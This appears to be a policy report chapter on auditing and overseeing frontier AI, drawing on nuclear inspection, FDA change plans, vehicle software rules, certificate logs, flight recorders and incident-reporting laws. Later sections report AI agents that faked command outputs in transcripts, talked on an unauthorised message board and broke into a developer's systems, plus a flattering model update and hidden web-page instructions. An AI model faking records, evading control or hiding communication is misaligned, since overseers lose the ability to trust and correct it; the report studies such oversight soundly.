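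The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed have a good precedent in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each working nuclear plant, where they can walk around and talk to operators every day. They normally leave after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Plant owners pay most of the commission's costs through compulsory fees, but the inspectors are federal employees and a plant can't dismiss them. By contrast, OpenAI's assessors work for weeks or months under agreements with OpenAI, on topics that OpenAI accepted.

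| AI arrangement | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Notified bodies | Developers don't have to use a verifier |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Auditors of listed companies | No established auditing standards |
| White House accord | Corporate rules after Enron | No legal force and no oversight board |
| Embedded evaluators | Resident nuclear inspectors | The developer agrees to the terms and can decline to renew |

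Illinois, which makes audits compulsory without licensing the auditors, comes closest to Gujarat's ordinary system. It bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors can still have a reason to please clients who might rehire them. Gujarat's plants didn't need to promise a bonus for a low reading, because auditors knew the plants could hire somebody else the next year.

None of the enacted laws or company pledges has the combination of features that Duflo and her co-authors tested. The closest proposal came from Anthropic. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

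### Is capture more likely in AI?

Regulatory capture happens when the people who oversee an industry come to serve its interests. It can happen without bribery, for example when an evaluator depends on one client, hopes to work for it later or has heard only its side.

Several conditions in AI make it likely that developers will capture their auditors. An accountant who loses a client can look for another among thousands of listed companies, but an evaluator of frontier models that upsets one of five developers may lose a fifth of its market, and the other four will notice. The evaluators are also tiny compared with the companies they examine.

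Experts move between AI companies and their overseers because few other people understand the work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. After working on it, one joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California Office of Emergency Services. There is no suggestion that any of them behaved improperly. A state that barred everyone with such connections from overseeing AI would have few experts left.

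Older industries have had this problem too. Boeing is the only large American maker of airliners, and four firms audit most big listed companies. In accounting, even the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors, was vulnerable. KPMG hired staff from the board, and some KPMG employees obtained its confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Capture is probably more likely in AI, but the small number of companies can't be the only reason. By the time of these scandals, aviation and accounting had experienced agencies and written standards. AI auditors have neither to rely on when a developer disputes their findings.

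Those who favour private auditors reply that a state agency might be independent but useless. In 2024 Stein and colleagues found typical American salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers, compared with $113,000 to $128,000 for aircraft engineers. Leading developers pay experienced researchers far more, while the main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Private firms can match market salaries more closely, and they can move faster. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors about two months after promising them, while California's agency has more than a year to write its criteria.

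Governments pay AI researchers less than AI companies do, but they can still recruit some of them. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired senior researchers who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has tested models before release. Some people will accept its unusual access and public purpose in place of a higher salary, but hiring hundreds this way would be harder.

A government also gains expertise by doing audits. In aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped them write clearer guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. If governments leave AI auditing to private firms from the start, they may never learn enough to tell a good audit from a bad one.

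Who employs the auditors matters less than this debate suggests. In Gujarat the auditors were private throughout, and they reported more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them and somebody started checking their work. A government could do the same for AI by charging developers a compulsory fee, assigning private auditors at market rates, and keeping its own smaller staff to repeat some of the tests and handle the most sensitive ones. Money would not be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum price of a second-level audit at $1 million, so ten audits a year would cost at least $10 million, about as much as California's agency expected to spend on an auditor register.

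The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had many who could measure pollution. If only three organisations can examine a model's internals, and one of them recently worked for the developer, only two are left to assign at random.

It also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose an auditor would lose $2 million in future work by reporting a serious flaw, and the regulator rechecks one audit in five and always detects a false report. To deter the auditor, the penalty has to be more than

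$2 million / 0.2 = $10 million.

A small firm can't pay that, so the regulator would have to threaten to revoke the firm's licence. But when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the five largest accounting firms became four, and governments have worried since then about losing another. If there were only three qualified AI auditors, banning one could leave developers unable to get the audits the law required, and the auditors would know that the regulator was reluctant to ban them.

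## After approval: changes, monitoring and accident records

A frontier developer may replace a model before its auditor has finished the report, whereas a pollution auditor in Gujarat can return to the same chimney a year later. In 2025 OpenAI released new models about every two months: GPT-4.5 in February, GPT-4.1 and o3 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

Developers also change models without renaming them. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's quantitative tests had looked good, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days.

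Medical devices, cars and aircraft change after approval too, and their regulators have had to decide which changes need a new review.

### Changes agreed in advance

An American maker of medical devices normally needs a new review from the FDA, the federal regulator of medicines and devices, before making a change that could significantly affect safety. For software that learns from data, nearly every retraining could require one. Since the end of 2022, a statute has therefore let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, asks for three things in the plan:

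- a short list of specific changes that the maker intends to make
- the method for making and testing each change, including the pass mark
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

If a change is on the list and the maker follows the agreed method, it can release the change without asking again. The guidance illustrates this with invented devices:

| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new review |
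|---|---|---|
| Warns hospital staff that a patient is becoming unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and still detects enough real cases | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Analyses pictures of skin for a doctor | Running on new smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or advising patients directly |
| Recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, if the maker departs from the agreed test method |

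In the hospital example, the maker compares each retrained version with the original device instead of the previous version. Suppose the original detects 92% of unstable patients and the plan tolerates a loss of 2 percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each pass and together lower detection to 82%. With every version compared to the original, none that passes should fall much below 90%.

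An AI developer could use a plan like this for the filter that screens a model's answers, retraining it every month as long as it still blocked 99% of a secret set of dangerous requests. This works much less well for a new frontier model, because nobody can list in advance what a larger training run will enable it to do. The software in the FDA's hospital example also gains an unplanned ability, but the maker needs a new review because it wants to advertise that ability. A model that unexpectedly learns to break into networks is dangerous whether or not its developer advertises this. A plan for frontier AI would therefore need to trigger a new review based on what the model can do in tests, using criteria such as the capability thresholds that developers already publish.

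The arrangement also relies on the maker to judge whether a change fits the plan. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine those changes when the maker next applies for a review, although it can seize devices if the maker departs from the plan.

### Software updates for cars

In May 2018, *Consumer Reports* found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, longer than a large pickup truck needs. Tesla sent out a software update within days, and the same car then stopped in 133 feet. A bad update could have made the braking worse just as quickly, and either change would have made the old test results wrong.

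UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, covers both the vehicle and the carmaker's procedure for updating it. The certificate for the procedure lasts at most three years unless the authority extends it, according to Intecs Solutions (2021), an engineering firm. For every update, the carmaker records the purpose, the approved systems it might affect, whether those systems still comply, and whether the update passed its tests. The carmaker must also check whether the update makes earlier test results or the approval documents outdated. A new radio menu would normally need only the record, while a change to the brakes may need an extension of the approval.

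Each approved software configuration has an identification number. According to itemis, a software company, the carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions the number stands for. The approval authority keeps its documents for at least 10 years after the vehicle's production ends, so an investigator can look up what it approved.

Certifying the update procedure suits AI better than certifying every version, because a developer's release procedure changes more slowly than its models. An identification number for an AI product would have to cover its instructions, filters and tools as well as its weights. Deciding which functions an update affects is the harder step to copy, because retraining a neural network can change any of them.

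### A January audit in March

Brundage and colleagues suggest basing how often something is audited on how fast it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Automatic monitoring would cover the settings and behaviour of the public interface, which can change daily. Between reviews, a finding would lapse if one of its stated conditions no longer held.

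Suppose that in January an auditor examines a chatbot that can only write text. In March the developer lets it browse the web, run programs and send email, without changing its weights.

| Finding in January | Condition | Status in March |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | It can't run programs | Lapses, because it can now try an attack, read the error message and try again |
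| The filters stop 99% of dangerous requests that users type | The model reads only what users type | Survives for typed requests, but not for instructions hidden in a web page or email |
| The model misreads 1 invoice in 1,000 | Same weights and instructions, no tools | Survives for customers who leave the tools off |
| Staff can stop the model within five minutes | It acts only on the developer's servers | Lapses until somebody tests whether programs it has started elsewhere stop too |
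| Fewer than 20 employees can copy the weights | Same servers and permissions | Survives if the new tools can't reach those servers |
| The safety team approves every release | Staff follow the procedure | Survives if the team approved the March change |

In March, a customer who compared only the weights would have concluded that nothing had changed. The auditor needs to repeat the cyberattack and shutdown tests, extend the filter test and ask a few questions about the rest. This is much cheaper than a new audit.

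Letting findings lapse separately also keeps more of the audit useful. Suppose an audit has six findings that each depend on one condition, and each condition has a 5% chance of failing in any month, independently of the others. After a year, each finding has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of still being valid, while a single certificate that requires all six conditions to hold has a 2.5% chance (0.95⁷²).

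Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to trigger a new assessment. If every small change triggers one, almost no finding will stay valid for long, and auditors will spend their time on trivial updates. If the developer decides, it has a reason to call every change small. The FDA and UN rules let the maker decide first but require records that a regulator can check later, which seems a reasonable starting point for AI.

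### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that confirms who controls a website. When a browser connects to a bank, the site presents a certificate signed by such an authority, which the browser uses to confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. In 2011 any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any website, so carelessness at one authority could put users of any website at risk.

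Outside auditors had certified DigiNotar against a European standard. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar detected the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, encountered that certificate, which let somebody read supposedly private traffic between users and Google.

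The fraud became public in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in his Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. The security firm Fox-IT then found that a single administrator login with a weak password gave access to all of DigiNotar's certificate servers, and that its public web servers ran outdated software. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

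A better audit might have found the weak password, but no audit done in the spring could have detected that an intruder was issuing certificates in July.

### Logs that anyone can check

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose specification came out in 2013. It works in four steps:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed, dated promise to add it, usually within 24 hours.
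3. The browser rejects a certificate that comes without such promises. Chrome has applied this rule to all new public certificates since 2018.
4. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates that they never requested.

The logs use a mathematical structure that makes it hard for an operator to remove an entry secretly. Software calculates a fingerprint for every certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint represents the whole log. A change to any certificate changes that last fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

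In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for its own domain that it had not requested. Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec underwent regular audits. It first admitted issuing 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec then reported another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

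The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and a victim may notice it too late. The logs also don't cover password or physical security, so authorities still undergo audits.

An AI developer could make a log entry whenever it deploys a new version of a model, internally or publicly. The entry could contain fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters, a list of the model's tools, and the audit findings that still apply. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an auditor who later sees the weights can confirm that they match the log. Developers could also log each safety evaluation before running it, so that outsiders would notice if a result never appeared.

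Such a log would be harder to use than Google's. Google recognised the false certificate immediately because it knew which certificates it had requested. A customer of an AI company has no list of the versions that should exist, so auditors with inside access would have to do most of the checking. They would also need a way to confirm that the model answering customers matches its entry in the log, such as the secure hardware that Google and AVERI used to test Gemini.

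### Flight recorders and investigators

In the 1950s the Australian scientist David Warren worked on the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and proposed a device to preserve the crew's last words and the aircraft's instrument readings. Newer American airliners must record at least 88 kinds of flight data and keep the most recent 25 hours.

Cockpit voice recorders on American aircraft long kept only the last two hours of sound. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress has since required 25 hours of voice recording. AI companies that delete agents' transcripts after a few weeks could lose evidence in the same way, since some incidents come to light much later.

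Falco and colleagues point out that data from a recorder is only part of an investigation. People also have to interview witnesses, examine wreckage and work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. In the United States this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975. It can demand records and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. It makes recommendations, which regulators and companies may reject.

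Under international rules, the purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the NTSB's final reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives people one less reason to hide mistakes. The board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise it. After the 737 MAX crashes, the board found fault with the assumptions about pilots' reactions that Boeing had used and the FAA had accepted.

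Manufacturers take part in these investigations because they know their aircraft best, but the NTSB sets the conditions. In 2024 it restricted Boeing's access to information about the Alaska Airlines case after a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters.

### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

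In 1976 the FAA and NASA began a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports, but it can't use them to calculate how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

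Falco and colleagues cite good evidence that reporting and acting on near misses improves safety. They would require companies to publish anonymous data on each incident involving a highly automated system. This goes further than American aviation, which publishes only combined analyses, and only to the extent that an industry safety group approves.

Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in frontier AI. A report that a pilot misread an approach chart could come from thousands of people, but a detailed report that an agent escaped from a particular kind of training environment might fit only one company.

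### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, two of Falco's co-authors, proposed a flight recorder for robots in a 2017 paper, *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes. The draft describes a device or piece of software that securely records a robot's sensor readings, movements and control decisions.

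To work out how investigators would use it, Winfield, Jirotka and others imagined an accident in which a neighbour sees an elderly woman lying on the floor at home. Paramedics find her care robot wandering aimlessly, although it was supposed to call for help if she stopped moving. Investigators would want to know whether the robot failed to detect her, detected her but misjudged the situation, or tried to call and couldn't connect. The woman may remember nothing and the neighbour arrived too late to see what happened, so the answer has to come from the robot's records.

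The group also planned to stage accidents using real robots, with volunteers as witnesses. Staging accidents can show which records investigators lack, but not whether manufacturers would install the recorder or hand over the data after a death.

Carmakers already fit simpler recorders:

| Recorder | What it keeps | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight data recorder | At least 88 kinds of data, for 25 hours | What the aircraft did and which controls the crew moved |
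| Car event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar data for about 5 seconds before a crash | Whether the driver braked |
| Recorder required by the UN rules on automated lane keeping | At least 2,500 entries showing when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over | Whether the person or the system was driving |
| Ethical black box (draft) | Sensor readings, movements and decisions | What the robot detected and how it responded |

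The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. Together, the two car recorders can show who was driving and how fast, but not why an automated system failed to recognise a pedestrian. The ethical black box is meant to help explain such failures.

A language model's transcript comes closer still, because it can include what the model read, the reasoning it wrote down and every command it gave. Investigators can't assume that the written reasoning caused the model's behaviour, but they would have much more evidence than five seconds of speed and braking data.

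### Duties to report AI incidents

Frontier developers now have legal duties to report some incidents in several places. The rules in California, New York and the EU differ mainly in how quickly a developer must act:

| Rule | In force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
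| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's law is aimed at serious harm and doesn't work as a system for reporting near misses. Developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that escaped onto another company's servers and hurt nobody might not have to be reported under either rule.

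*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage risks while giving the government ways to verify their claims. It adds that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

A reporting duty can fail even when the company has excellent records. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of this, but its first written reports to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. The regulator learned of it only because more evidence came out. Cruise later paid the regulator $1.5 million and admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had filed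 a false report.

None of the three laws creates an independent accident investigator for AI. The Decoder reported that METR has called on developers to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and have the worst cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early attempt at such an investigation. The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their records and the limits on their work in unusual detail.

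They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and initially gave them about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

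Several things limited what they could establish:

- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Besides the behaviour's origins in training, these left out how well the safeguards had worked and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved.
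- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important without the report noting the fact.
- Small parts of many transcripts were missing, and individual actions had no exact times.
- Agents had faked the output of commands in at least 96 transcripts. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out better ones that they had missed.
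- The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, with worse judgement than human experts.

Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because airlines can't refuse its investigations.

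### Does AI change too fast to certify?

Critics of certification argue that by the time an auditor has certified a model, the developer will be selling another one. The history of FIPS 140 supports this argument, since vendors released version after version during the long waits for certificates. So does the case of DigiNotar, whose certificate was valid while an intruder was using its systems.

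In most older industries, though, certification partly determines the pace of change. Boeing can't sell an aircraft with redesigned flight controls until the FAA approves it. A government could make AI releases wait for approval too. Developers can fairly object that this would also delay repairs, as it does for cryptographic software. One compromise would let them restrict a model immediately but make them wait before giving it new tools or abilities. A restriction can also do harm, for example if a stricter filter blocks urgent medical questions, but a developer can usually reverse it quickly.

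Supporters of audits reply that software is easier to keep checking than hardware. UL's inspectors visit a factory about four times a year to check that products still match the approved sample, while a computer can compare a model's fingerprint with the approved version's every time the model starts. An auditor can also keep a copy of the January model and run the same tests on it and its successor. At one cent per question, repeating a 10,000-question test costs $100.

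The transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry recorded more about how agents reached their decisions than any flight recorder has preserved about a group of people. But many of them ran to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even if each had contained only one million, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. Unlike aircraft, agents can also tamper with records, and they had done so with some of these, so developers need to store logs where agents can't change them.

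The pace of change is a good argument against a single certificate that covers a whole model for a fixed period. It is a weak argument against auditing what changes slowly, such as who can copy the weights or who must approve a release, and it does not weaken the case for keeping logs. Inexpensive tests can be repeated between audits, but they detect only the problems someone has thought to test for. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, experts have to design a new test, which can take weeks, and a regulator has to decide whether to delay the release until the test is ready.
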